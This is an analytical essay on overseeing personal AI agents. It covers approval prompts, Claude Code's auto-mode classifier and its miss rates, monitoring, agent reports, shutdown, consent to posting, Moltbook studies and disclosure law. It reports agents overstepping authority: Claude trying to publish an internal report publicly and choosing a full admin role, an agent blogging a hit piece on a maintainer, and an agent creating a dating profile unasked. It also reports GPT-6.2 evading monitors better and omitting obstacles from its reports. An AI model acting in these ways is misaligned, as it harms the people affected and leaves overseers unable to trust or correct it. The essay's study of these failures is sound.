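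The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that the habit builds up within a single session, though part of the fall could arise because testers who click quickly may reach 50 requests sooner. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people might look more closely at a request to delete their own family photos. Anthropic published the study in support of a product change that reduces interruptions. Even so, testers refused a plainly dangerous command only one time in seven, so approvals would look unreliable even if the study considerably underestimated how often people refuse such commands.

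Experienced users still supervise their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

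That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes users caught. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who no longer approve each step also have more unapproved work to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that its default settings push beginners towards manual approval.

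The bigger difficulty is that these data overwhelmingly concern software. A programmer can run and test the code before anyone else uses it, and is often at the keyboard while the agent works. OpenAI emphasises that dot users can step in at any time, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, but a parent can't step in if they are asleep when the agent texts the whole class.

The agent can also pause to ask the user a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. An agent asks only if something in its context makes the next step look uncertain, and apparently nothing did when Muse merged the two party guests into one.

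### Asking less often

Fewer approval requests can be safer. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 40 actions a week that could each trigger a request, and that on average 0.4 of them are wrong. A user who hurries through all 40 requests catches 20% of the mistakes, or 0.08 a week. If the agent asks only about the five most important actions, which account for 0.3 of the 0.4 mistakes, the user has time to read them properly and catches 90% of those, or 0.27 a week.

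| Approach | Mistakes among reviewed actions | Share caught | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 40 quickly | 0.4 | 20% | 0.32 |
| Review the 5 weightiest carefully | 0.3 | 90% | 0.03 reviewed + 0.10 unreviewed = 0.13 |
| Review 5 carefully, with mistakes spread evenly over all 40 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.005 reviewed + 0.35 unreviewed = 0.355 |

Reviewing fewer requests more carefully needn't take more time. Forty requests at three seconds each take two minutes, as do five at 24 seconds each. Over a year, a user who rushes through forty at a time lets through about 17 mistakes, compared with about seven for a user who carefully reviews five.

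The last row shows what the advantage depends on. If the five chosen actions are no riskier than the rest, careful review of those five does slightly worse than hurried review of everything. Selective review lets fewer mistakes through when

s · c > h

where s is the share of all mistakes that falls among the selected actions, c is the share of those that the user catches, and h is the share that the user catches when reviewing everything. With s = 0.75 and h = 0.2, the user has to catch only about 27% of the mistakes in the five actions to come out ahead. Choosing the right five therefore matters more than perfect attention.

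Counting mistakes also understates the benefit of choosing well which actions to review. If users review the actions where a mistake would do the most harm, the 0.1 that gets through unreviewed should be mostly minor mistakes, such as a badly filed receipt.

### A separate automated check

Software can review actions that the user doesn't. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block each action before it runs. It checks whether the action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

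In two incidents at Anthropic, Claude exceeded its authority while pursuing a legitimate aim, which is the kind of mistake the check can catch. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It stopped 800 commands that a human had approved, and humans stopped six that it had allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different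 work.

Outside evidence is more mixed. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Before the August results, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the check missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, particularly in file edits that it didn't monitor. Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, especially for prompt injection, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

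On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The published figures still concern coding. A classifier can learn that code from a private project shouldn't go to a public site, but it can't detect that a grandmother doesn't want her cousins to hear about her knee unless it has that information. A good check for family life would therefore need access to more of the family's private information.

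A check can also become less effective when a user grants a broad permission, as may have happened with "Allow Always" in the keyboard sale. Claude Code's auto mode suspends any standing permission broad enough to allow arbitrary code, and restores it when the user leaves the mode. A personal agent could suspend a "message anyone" permission in the same way.

OpenAI also monitors dots, with safeguards that can pause or stop one when they detect malicious instructions or behaviour, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that one failure needn't cause harm, and explains that monitors use a model's reasoning as well as its actions. This works less well if the reasoning omits what the model is about to do. OpenAI's report on its GPT-6.2 models,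 quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Monitoring for malicious behaviour also isn't designed to catch ordinary mistakes, such as booking dinner for the wrong evening.

### Activity records and the agent's own report

Users need to know what an agent has done. Dots show their work as in progress, scheduled or completed, and users can open a dot's cloud computer to see what it is doing. These displays help, but "completed" may mean only that the agent has stopped working on the task.

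A record can come from two places. The software around the model can log each tool request with its time, recipient and result. The model can also write a summary, such as "I've reminded everyone about tonight." People naturally read the summary, although it is weaker evidence than the log.

The model writes its summary from the same text it used to do the task. If it misread a date, the summary will probably repeat the mistake, which may be why Vo's agent reported success with the family calendar. Asking the agent why it did something doesn't solve this, because the model also produces that explanation from its context, and the explanation may not match what caused the action. Muse's answer to Aten about his messages didn't match what he found either.

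A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, according to the passage quoted in thezvi. If an agent sends four prayer reminders and the one to the grandmother fails, "The reminders have gone out" is nearly true, but she still misses the prayer. The tests don't measure how often this happens with family errands, but they do show that users can't count on a newer model to report more fully than the last one.

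The best evidence of what an agent has done usually comes from outside the agent. Benning learned about the bikini from the shop's confirmation email. A sent-messages folder shows what went out and to whom, and a bank statement shows what the user paid. Tom's Guide recommends that users tell a dot to verify that something has happened before reporting it as done. For a refund, it distinguishes between finding the policy, submitting the request and receiving the money. The instruction is worth giving, but users should still check that the money has arrived.

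Users won't check everything, and a few spot checks catch consistent errors much better than random ones. If 2% of reminders go wrong at random, a user who checks five a week has about a 10% chance of seeing an error that week (1 − 0.98⁵). If an agent uses the wrong dawn angle to calculate prayer times every day, the first comparison with the family's timetable will reveal the error. Spot checks are therefore most useful soon after the user sets up or changes a standing instruction.

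### Undo and shutdown

Software can often reverse a change to its own data, such as a moved file or a new calendar entry, but it can't always reverse the consequences. Benning had her agent cancel the unwanted dinner and ask the restaurant not to charge the no-show fee, which worked only because the restaurant agreed. She could only hope to return the bikini when it arrived.

Some actions cause permanent losses that are easy to miss. Tom's Guide mentions giving up an old subscription rate that the company no longer offers. The user can resubscribe, but only at a different price. An agent may treat the cancellation as fully reversible because it can subscribe again.

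When an agent keeps making mistakes, the user should stop it before repairing anything. Otherwise the agent may repeat the mistakes during the repair, as Vo's did.

Stopping a personal agent can take several steps. A user can pause a dot from its profile, but Tom's Guide warns that separately scheduled tasks and work the dot has passed to OpenAI's other tools may need to be stopped one by one. Users can look for these in the list of scheduled work. Closing the Muse app doesn't stop Muse. Switching off the computer that runs OpenClaw stops its timer, but not jobs the agent has already set up on other services.

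Disconnecting an app cuts off new access through that connection, but it doesn't erase what a dot has already retained from the app. To end the arrangement completely, a user has to stop the scheduled work, disconnect the accounts and deal with the memory separately.

Shutting down an agent also stops its useful tasks. If a father pauses the agent after a bad purchase, the grandmother's prayer reminder and the medication log may stop, and the rest of the family may not know. Before relying on an agent for anything important, a family should decide who will take over its tasks when it is off.

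### Which actions merit approval

Reversibility is a good place to start when deciding which actions need approval. Irreversible actions may be more common for personal agents than in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool requests from business customers and developers, of which it classified only 0.8% as irreversible. About half of that sample was for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Sending messages is a large part of what a personal agent does, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

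When a family decides which of an agent's actions need approval, it has to consider how much harm a mistake would do and who would bear it, as well as whether the action can be undone. If the family required approval for everything irreversible, it would have to approve every prayer reminder, because nobody can unsend one that a relative has read, even though most mistakes in these reminders do little harm.

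| Action | Can the user reverse it? | Cost of a mistake | Effect on others | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a game to the user's own calendar | Yes | Usually small | Little | Act and record it |
| Send the usual prayer reminder to the family group | No | Usually small | Small, and they expect it | Approve the standing instruction once |
| Add someone to the group that gets the reminder | Only for later messages | Possibly large | Reveals the family's religion | Ask |
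| Buy something with a card, credit or points | Sometimes | The price and the trouble of a return | Usually small | Ask, perhaps above a small limit |
| Book a restaurant with a no-show fee | Until the deadline | $50 a head in Benning's case | The restaurant holds a table | Ask |
| Email a teacher about a child | No | Hard to predict | Affects the child and the teacher | Ask, with the exact text |
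| Permanently delete family photographs | No | Large | The whole family loses them | Block, or ask every time |
| Take another customer's place on a waiting list | Perhaps not | Little for the user | Somebody loses a place | Block |

The user's approval cannot make the last row acceptable, because the place belongs to someone else. The agent should ask the user before posting publicly, because the post can reach strangers who may copy it.

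A useful approval request shows what the user needs to know to decide: for an email, the exact wording and every recipient; for a purchase, the full price, including delivery, taxes and any recurring charge. A request that reads only "Allow this action?" leaves out these details, and users who have to open another screen to find them will often just tap yes.

The agent also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. It should treat silence about a purchase as a refusal. That rule would have prevented the bikini purchase in Benning's case. A dawn prayer reminder can't wait for an answer from someone who is still asleep, so the family has to approve it in advance and check the timetable before the first reminder.

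## Speaking and publishing in the user's name

When an agent publishes a post under its user's name, readers judge the user for it. An activity log can show that the agent published the post, but readers never see the log. Whether that judgment is fair depends on what the user agreed to before the post went out.

### Four degrees of consent

Astral Codex Ten guessed that instructions to Moltbook agents ranged from exact text to "Post about whatever you want". Between these extremes, for example, the agent can write a draft for the user to approve, or the user can set a topic and leave the rest to the agent.

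| What the user does | What the user has endorsed | What a reader will probably assume |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the text | The wording and the claims | On the user's account, that the user wrote it; on an agent's account, wrongly, that the agent did |
| Approves the final draft | The claims and the decision to publish them | On the user's account, that the user wrote it |
| Sets only the topic | Posts on that subject | That the user shares the views expressed |
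| Lets the agent post freely | The existence of the account, and some risk of embarrassment | On the user's account, that the user is speaking; on an agent's account, that the views are the agent's own |

A user who approves a post without reading it has endorsed little more than its topic. People who approve dozens of items in a row tend to stop reading them, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggested.

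Readers tend to overestimate how much a person endorses by giving an agent a topic. A father who tells an agent to write about Muslim family life has agreed to posts on that subject but not to any particular religious ruling in them, though readers may well attribute such a ruling to him.

Readers take a first-person message from the user's own account as the user's word, which is why the buyer in the keyboard sale had no reason to doubt "Yep I'm here!" A separate account whose name marks it as an agent's changes what readers assume, without extra supervision. It doesn't fully protect the user, because people may still trace the account to its owner, and on Moltbook the owner's public tweet makes that easy.

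### Approval after the fact

Najib seemed pleased when his agent, AI-Noon, introduced itself to another Indonesian's agent. Being pleased afterwards doesn't mean an owner agreed beforehand, though the law sometimes treats the two alike.

In agency law, a principal can ratify an act that a human agent had no authority to perform, which gives the act the same effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, the principal must know the material facts, and ratification can't take away rights that other people acquired in the meantime. Software isn't an agent in this legal sense, but both conditions apply well by analogy.

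An owner who likes one of his agent's posts may not have seen the rest, so his approval covers only that post. He also can't approve on behalf of any relatives the post mentions.

Relying on approval after the fact is a problem even when a post affects only the owner, because the owner can stop the post only if asked beforehand. If Najib had disliked the introduction, he could only have deleted it after others had read it. Owners are also more likely to announce their approval when things turn out well, so a collection of happy tweets would make unsupervised posting look better than it is.

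If an agent publishes a single harmless post without asking, and its owner would have said yes anyway, perhaps nobody has lost anything. The owner's later approval means that he now stands behind the post, and it is some evidence of what he would allow next time, but the agent didn't have that evidence when it published. If he wants similar posts in future, he can turn his approval into a standing instruction, with limits on the subject and on what the agent may reveal about other people.

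### Who was speaking on Moltbook

Readers of Moltbook usually couldn't tell how far a user had consented to a post. Alexander argued that the comments came too fast for people to have dictated them all. He also reported one man's claim that his agent had founded Crustafarianism, the site's lobster-themed religion, while the man was asleep.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from scheduled activity by looking at when agents posted. An OpenClaw agent that follows its timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it whenever the mood strikes should produce uneven ones. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

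CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.16. Another agent posts at intervals of 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 0.3 hours, which gives a CoV of about 1.2. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced.

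The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days, but only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed to classify them. Li classified 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and Crustafarianism, to the first account that posted each one. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account.

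Uneven timing can arise without a person, however. Imagine an agent that wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so

CoV = √(1 − *p*)

This agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three quarters of its wake-ups. If it posts at half of them, it scores about 0.71 and falls into the unclear group, even though no one has intervened. Random posting can't by itself push the long-run value above 1, but a server outage or a day of unusually lively threads could. The 15.3% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of agents running on their own.

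Li's other checks don't settle the matter, because neither promotional wording nor the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account was significantly associated with timing. The validation therefore depends on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. The paper contradicts itself about which accounts returned first. Li reports that irregular accounts did, making up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, but elsewhere explains that the scheduled agents came back before the human operators.

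*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) puts the share of active posters steered by people much lower, at about 15–20%. Its researchers first removed automated token spam, 58% of their raw posts, then used posting patterns and profile disclosures to judge which accounts people steered. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), based on 61 days of data, gives no percentage because its researchers couldn't tell autonomous accounts from those that people directed or operated.

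Part of the disagreement is about what counts as human influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners' files specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If those files count as human influence, a person shapes nearly every post, including those published while the owner is asleep. None of these methods can show whether an owner read a given post before it went out, which a reader would need to know to hold the owner to what it says.

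For a short time, readers of Moltbook couldn't be sure that a post came from the agent named on it. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz, a security company, found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may read and change what, but Moltbook had left those rules out. Anyone could read the login tokens of 1.5 million registered agents and post as any of them. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people owned those agents, and that Moltbook had no way to check whether a poster was an AI.

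Wiz first contacted the site on the evening of 31 January, and the last fix was in place just over three hours later. Between fixes, the researchers could still edit other people's posts, and they changed one to prove it. Wiz doesn't report that anyone had used the flaw to write or change posts under a particular agent's name. But a screenshot from those first days doesn't prove that the named agent wrote the post or that its owner had allowed it.

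### What agents revealed about their owners

An agent that writes its own posts also decides which facts about its owner to mention. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and examined the 44,588 posts those agents published in the site's first week. The researchers used a language model to flag personal information about the owner in each post. They kept only high-confidence flags and excluded anything already stated in the agent's public profile.

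The researchers found personal information about owners in 14.0% of posts, and 34.6% of agents had published at least one such post. About three quarters of these posts mentioned the owner's work, 27.2% a location, 12.9% family or other relationships, 12.2% money and 2.4% health. Most of the information was fairly mild. For example, helping "my human" with Android development counted as a disclosure about work. But one agent described its owner's haemophilia and his withdrawal from a medicine, and another wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts.

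The researchers checked samples by hand. Of the posts the model confidently marked as containing a disclosure, 12.0% did not contain one, and the model missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the posts it marked as having none. It also marked 3,381 posts with less confidence, and about 59% of those sampled contained real disclosures. Combining these rates gives an estimate that about 18% of posts contain a disclosure, so the published figure of 14.0% looks low.

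It is harder to tell whether the owners minded. Luo and colleagues call the disclosures unintended, but they couldn't see the owners' private instruction files, and some owners may have told their agents to share these things. According to Li, Moltbook's own skill file also suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Owners who installed the skill without reading it had in effect let the platform choose what their agents posted about.

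The study also found that agents wrote a little like their owners. Agents and owners were positively and significantly correlated on 37 of 43 features, such as subjects, mood and punctuation, and most of these correlations held among agents with no profile text. This fits Alexander's suggestion that an agent picks up a manner from its work. But the median correlation was only 0.067, so a reader can infer almost nothing about a particular owner from an agent's tone.

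*The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments, contained leaked access keys, strings that looked like passwords, and recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh saw that an AI had written the change and declined it. Willison (2026) reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

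The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, reproduces the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

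The operator denied ordering the attack and claimed not to have read the post before it appeared. Read literally, one sentence in the operator's statement is an admission of telling the agent what to say, but the word "not" is probably missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent published an apology. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

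The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. It did include an invitation for the agent to edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The operator may therefore not have chosen, or read, everything in the file that shaped the agent's character.

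Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He supports the first explanation by citing a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that followed each other too quickly for a person to have written them. But the operator is unverified and had an obvious reason to play down their part.

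If the operator's account is true, they had set a topic for the blog and given the agent free rein in its replies. They hadn't endorsed the attack, but they had waived the step that would have stopped it. Reading the 1,100-word post would have taken about five minutes. The operator explained that the blog was there so they could read what the agent was doing without getting messages from it. A private log would have served that purpose without publishing anything. (Who answers for defamation in such a case is a separate question.)

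An article with a human byline hadn't necessarily been checked either. The Shamblog reports that the technology magazine Ars Technica published coverage of the affair containing quotes that an AI had made up.

### The MoltMatch profiles

In the same month, Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had put him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report, Luo had wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do and had told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent made him a profile and began to screen possible dates.

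A dating site is a platform, so the instruction literally covers it. Most people would still expect the agent to ask first, since a dating profile presents its subject to strangers as available and describes what he is like. Luo was looking for love, but he didn't think the profile showed who he really was. Even if he had loved it, his approval would have come only after the profile existed. The people whose profiles the agent screened also had an interest in knowing whether Luo had chosen to be there.

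In a worse case that AFP found on the site, a popular profile under the name June Wu used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no agent and didn't use dating apps. A professor of digital innovation told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her pictures. Unlike Luo, Chong had given no instruction whose meaning could be argued over. No setting on an owner's agent would have protected her, so the site would have had to check that the person in the photographs had agreed to their use.

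### Who made the work, and who checked it

A person can be willing to publish a creative work under their own name without being its author. US copyright protects only what a human has created. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture for which the applicant had named his software as the sole author.

The harder cases involve a person who gives instructions. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with the tools then generally available, don't give users enough control over the result to be its authors. People can still hold copyright in text they wrote themselves, in their creative arrangement of generated material, or in creative changes they make to it. The Office had applied this approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images generated by Midjourney. The author kept the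 copyright in her text and in the arrangement of words and images, but not in the individual images.

Readers will therefore hold the user responsible for a draft the user approved, but approval does not make the user its legal author. If the father writes the narration for an animated mathematics lesson, he owns the narration. If he contributed only prompts to the agent's drawings and the program that produced them, probably nobody owns those. A stranger could then copy the animation, though not the narration. This hardly matters for a video the family watches at home, but it would matter to someone who hopes to sell a course. Anyone who registers such a work in the United States must also tell the Copyright Office about any AI-generated parts that are more than trivial.

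In March 2024, YouTube began to require a label on realistic content that AI had made or altered, such as a scene that never happened or a real person saying words they never said. It exempted clearly unrealistic material, such as animation, and the use of AI to help with scripts or ideas. So a cartoon lesson needs no label even if an agent made all of it, but a lifelike AI-generated video of a famous mathematician giving the same lesson needs one.

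In July 2025, YouTube renamed its rule against repetitious content "inauthentic content" and clarified that it won't pay for mass-produced videos under that rule. Using AI doesn't by itself stop a video from earning money, but an agent that publishes a lesson every day from one template, changing only the numbers, could cost its user the advertising income. Such an agent would probably break the rule sooner than a parent who makes one video a month.

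Neither rule ensures that the lesson is correct. Suppose an agent's program correctly plots y = √(x²) as a V, but the generated narration says that the square root cancels the square, so the graph is the line y = x. At x = −3, that would make y equal to −3, when it is actually 3. Software could catch this by trying a few numbers, but only if somebody has turned the spoken claim into an equation. A pupil new to square roots probably wouldn't notice.

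If the agent uploads the lesson itself, a viewer may be the first person able to catch the mistake. It is then awkward to fix, because YouTube doesn't let a creator replace the video behind an existing link. Someone who knows the subject should watch the finished video, with the sound on, before it goes up. If the user can't do that, a teacher or an older pupil might. A second model can help as an extra check, but it can make the same mistake as the first, and it can't take responsibility for what children learn.

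### What disclosure costs

Users have a reason to keep quiet about the agent's part. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from messages and analysis to art. People who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than people who didn't. The researchers attribute this to legitimacy, meaning that using AI seemed less proper for the role. Trust fell even when people explained that a human had reviewed the output or that AI had only done the proofreading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

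Later findings are mostly similar. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews studies that found similar penalties in news, but effects in both directions in advertising. It notes that the participants came only from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, so these studies don't show how a family in Indonesia, for example, would react. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed account of how AI had helped with a news article lowered readers' trust, while a one-line note left trust about the same as no note.

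In *LLM or Human?* (2026), disclosure raised trust among machine-learning experts judging research summaries, many of whom already favoured disclosure. When they didn't know who had written a summary, they looked for signs of AI instead of weighing the content, and a label made that search unnecessary. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines the same suspicion among Amazon book buyers, who guess whether unlabelled titles were written by AI. Leaving work unlabelled can therefore reduce trust too, and it may reduce trust in human authors who never used AI.

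Being found out is worse than owning up. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. People often take this as a selfish reason to disclose, but the argument has a gap. If disclosure costs *d* in trust, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, concealment is cheaper on average whenever

q < d / e

Suppose a user loses 10 points by disclosing AI authorship and 15 by being found out (invented figures). Concealment then loses fewer points on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. Research summarised in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that readers are poor at recognising AI text, so for private messages the chance is often much lower. A purely self-interested user would often stay silent, so the case for disclosure has to rest on what the user owes the recipients.

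Whether an audience needs to know that an agent wrote something in the user's name depends on what they use it for. Relatives who get a reminder at 17:45 need the prayer time to be right, and few would care whether an agent wrote it. A friend who gets a letter of condolence takes the act of writing it as a sign of care, so an agent's letter under the user's name misleads her even if every sentence is true. A pupil's parent mainly wants to know whether someone competent has checked the lesson.

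Some of the lost trust may be trust that the user hadn't earned. If viewers had assumed that a teacher made the video, and none did, their lower opinion is more accurate. The penalty isn't always so reasonable. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study of 565 people in which identical paintings got lower ratings for beauty when the label named an AI as the maker, although nothing on the canvas had changed. (One could reply that who made a painting is part of what it means, but that is easier to defend for meaning than for beauty.)

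On balance, users should disclose an agent's part where authorship would change how people rely on a message, even if disclosure makes the audience trust them less. A short note such as "My agent animated this, and I checked the maths" can cover both the agent's part and the user's, though the second half should be included only if it's true. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge, in comments published by the University of Arizona, that it is unknown whether such notes will keep reducing trust as AI becomes ordinary.

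### Article 50 and the private user

In the European Union, disclosure is partly a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). It assigns some duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and others to deployers, which use them. Three of these duties matter for personal agents.

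| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, sound and video | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

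The later marking date was a grace period for older systems, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, and that period has now ended. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

The deployer's duty to disclose has limits. Under the Act, a deepfake resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic, so an animated graph isn't one. Mondaq explains that works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A user who has properly read the final draft of an article and taken responsibility for it can therefore publish it without a label, but an article that the agent published unread needs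 one.

Most users of personal agents are not deployers under the Act, because its definition leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The European Commission applies this exemption even to someone who makes deepfakes privately and shares them on social media, but it doesn't seem to have held this generous reading consistently. In May, the blog ravinote (2026) quoted a passage from the draft guidelines under which a publicly available deepfake should *not* count as purely personal. A user who relies on the exemption for public posts would do well to check the final text.

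The Commission also treats activities that bring economic benefit differently, which limits the exemption. A father who posts lessons for fun is probably outside the Act. If his channel begins to earn regular advertising income, he may become a deployer even if the videos stay the same.

The provider still has duties even when the user has none. *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the draft guidelines explicitly covered AI agents. Under them, a provider that can't predict whether an agent will interact with a human should design it to disclose every time that it's an AI. An agent like Muse or dots could therefore have to notify people who never chose to deal with one, such as the buyer of a keyboard or the parent of a party guest.

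European privacy law can still apply to a user whom the AI Act doesn't cover. If a father in the EU lets his agent post publicly about his mother's prayers, he may not have to label the post as AI-made, but the GDPR's household exemption probably doesn't cover the post.

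## When agents deal with other people's agents

The buyer in the keyboard sale was a person, and he noticed something was wrong when nobody came to the door. If he had used an agent too, the two agents could have agreed on the price, place and time before either user looked at a phone.

Volume matters even more than speed. An agent can conduct fifty negotiations as easily as one, so a habit that costs its user a dollar per deal can cost fifty dollars. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, argues that when agents bargain with suppliers a firm couldn't afford to negotiate with individually, both gains and systematic errors multiply across the deals.

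Users also can't see how capable the other side's agent is. A person haggling with a car dealer knows the dealer has had more practice, but two agents may write equally fluent messages even when one is much better at bargaining.

Often no human is there to notice that something is odd. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. The agents carried on and agreed on a date. (The dog got its day out.)

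### Introductions

An introduction shares information about two people, and either may learn of it only afterwards. This may have happened to Najib when his agent met another Indonesian's agent on Moltbook.

Sending email through an agent also takes the sender almost no effort. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* profiles the agents that a research group at Northeastern University runs for its members. Mira, one of these agents, says it emailed everyone in the lab "before anyone told me to stop". *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week test of these agents, adds that the researchers had given them a list of names and told them to send greetings. Mira may have gone beyond those instructions, or the profile may exaggerate. A few unexpected emails do little harm inside a lab, but thousands of agents with the same habit would fill everyone's inbox.

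Agents can also pass on opinions about people. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that warned another about a researcher whose requests looked manipulative. The second agent, which had been complying with her, became more cautious and asked its owner for guidance. The warning was sensible, since the researcher was testing them. But an agent outside the lab wrongly and publicly accused one of the lab's agents of stealing a password. The accused agent had tried to delete the password at the request of the password's owner, who was not the agent's own user. If agents circulated a similar accusation about a person, that person might never see it or get a chance to answer.

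### Scheduling

Agents are well suited to scheduling meetings, because both users usually want the same result and software can compare calendars quickly. The main danger is that an agent gives more detail than necessary. *AgentCrypt* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that turns down a time by citing "a meeting with Dr. Smith". The other agent only needed to know that the time was taken.

*PiSAs* gives an example of how little information is needed to schedule a meeting. An operations lead has to arrange a review with two colleagues, Eli and Parker. She can choose Monday at 9, Tuesday at 10 or Wednesday at 10, in a room called Delta or one called Elm. Eli isn't free at the first two times, and his meetings shouldn't be in Delta, so the review takes place on Wednesday in Elm. Eli may have medical or legal reasons for these constraints, but knowing them wouldn't change the time or the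 room.

An agent that only declines meetings can still reveal private information if it declines enough of them. *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents with private calendars arrange meetings, distinguishes between leaks of event details and leaks through answers about availability. Suppose a user's agent declines every meeting around sunset, which means earlier hours in winter and later ones in summer. A colleague would probably not notice the pattern, but software that keeps every reply could infer that the user prays. An agent reveals less by offering three free times than by answering yes or no for every hour of the week.

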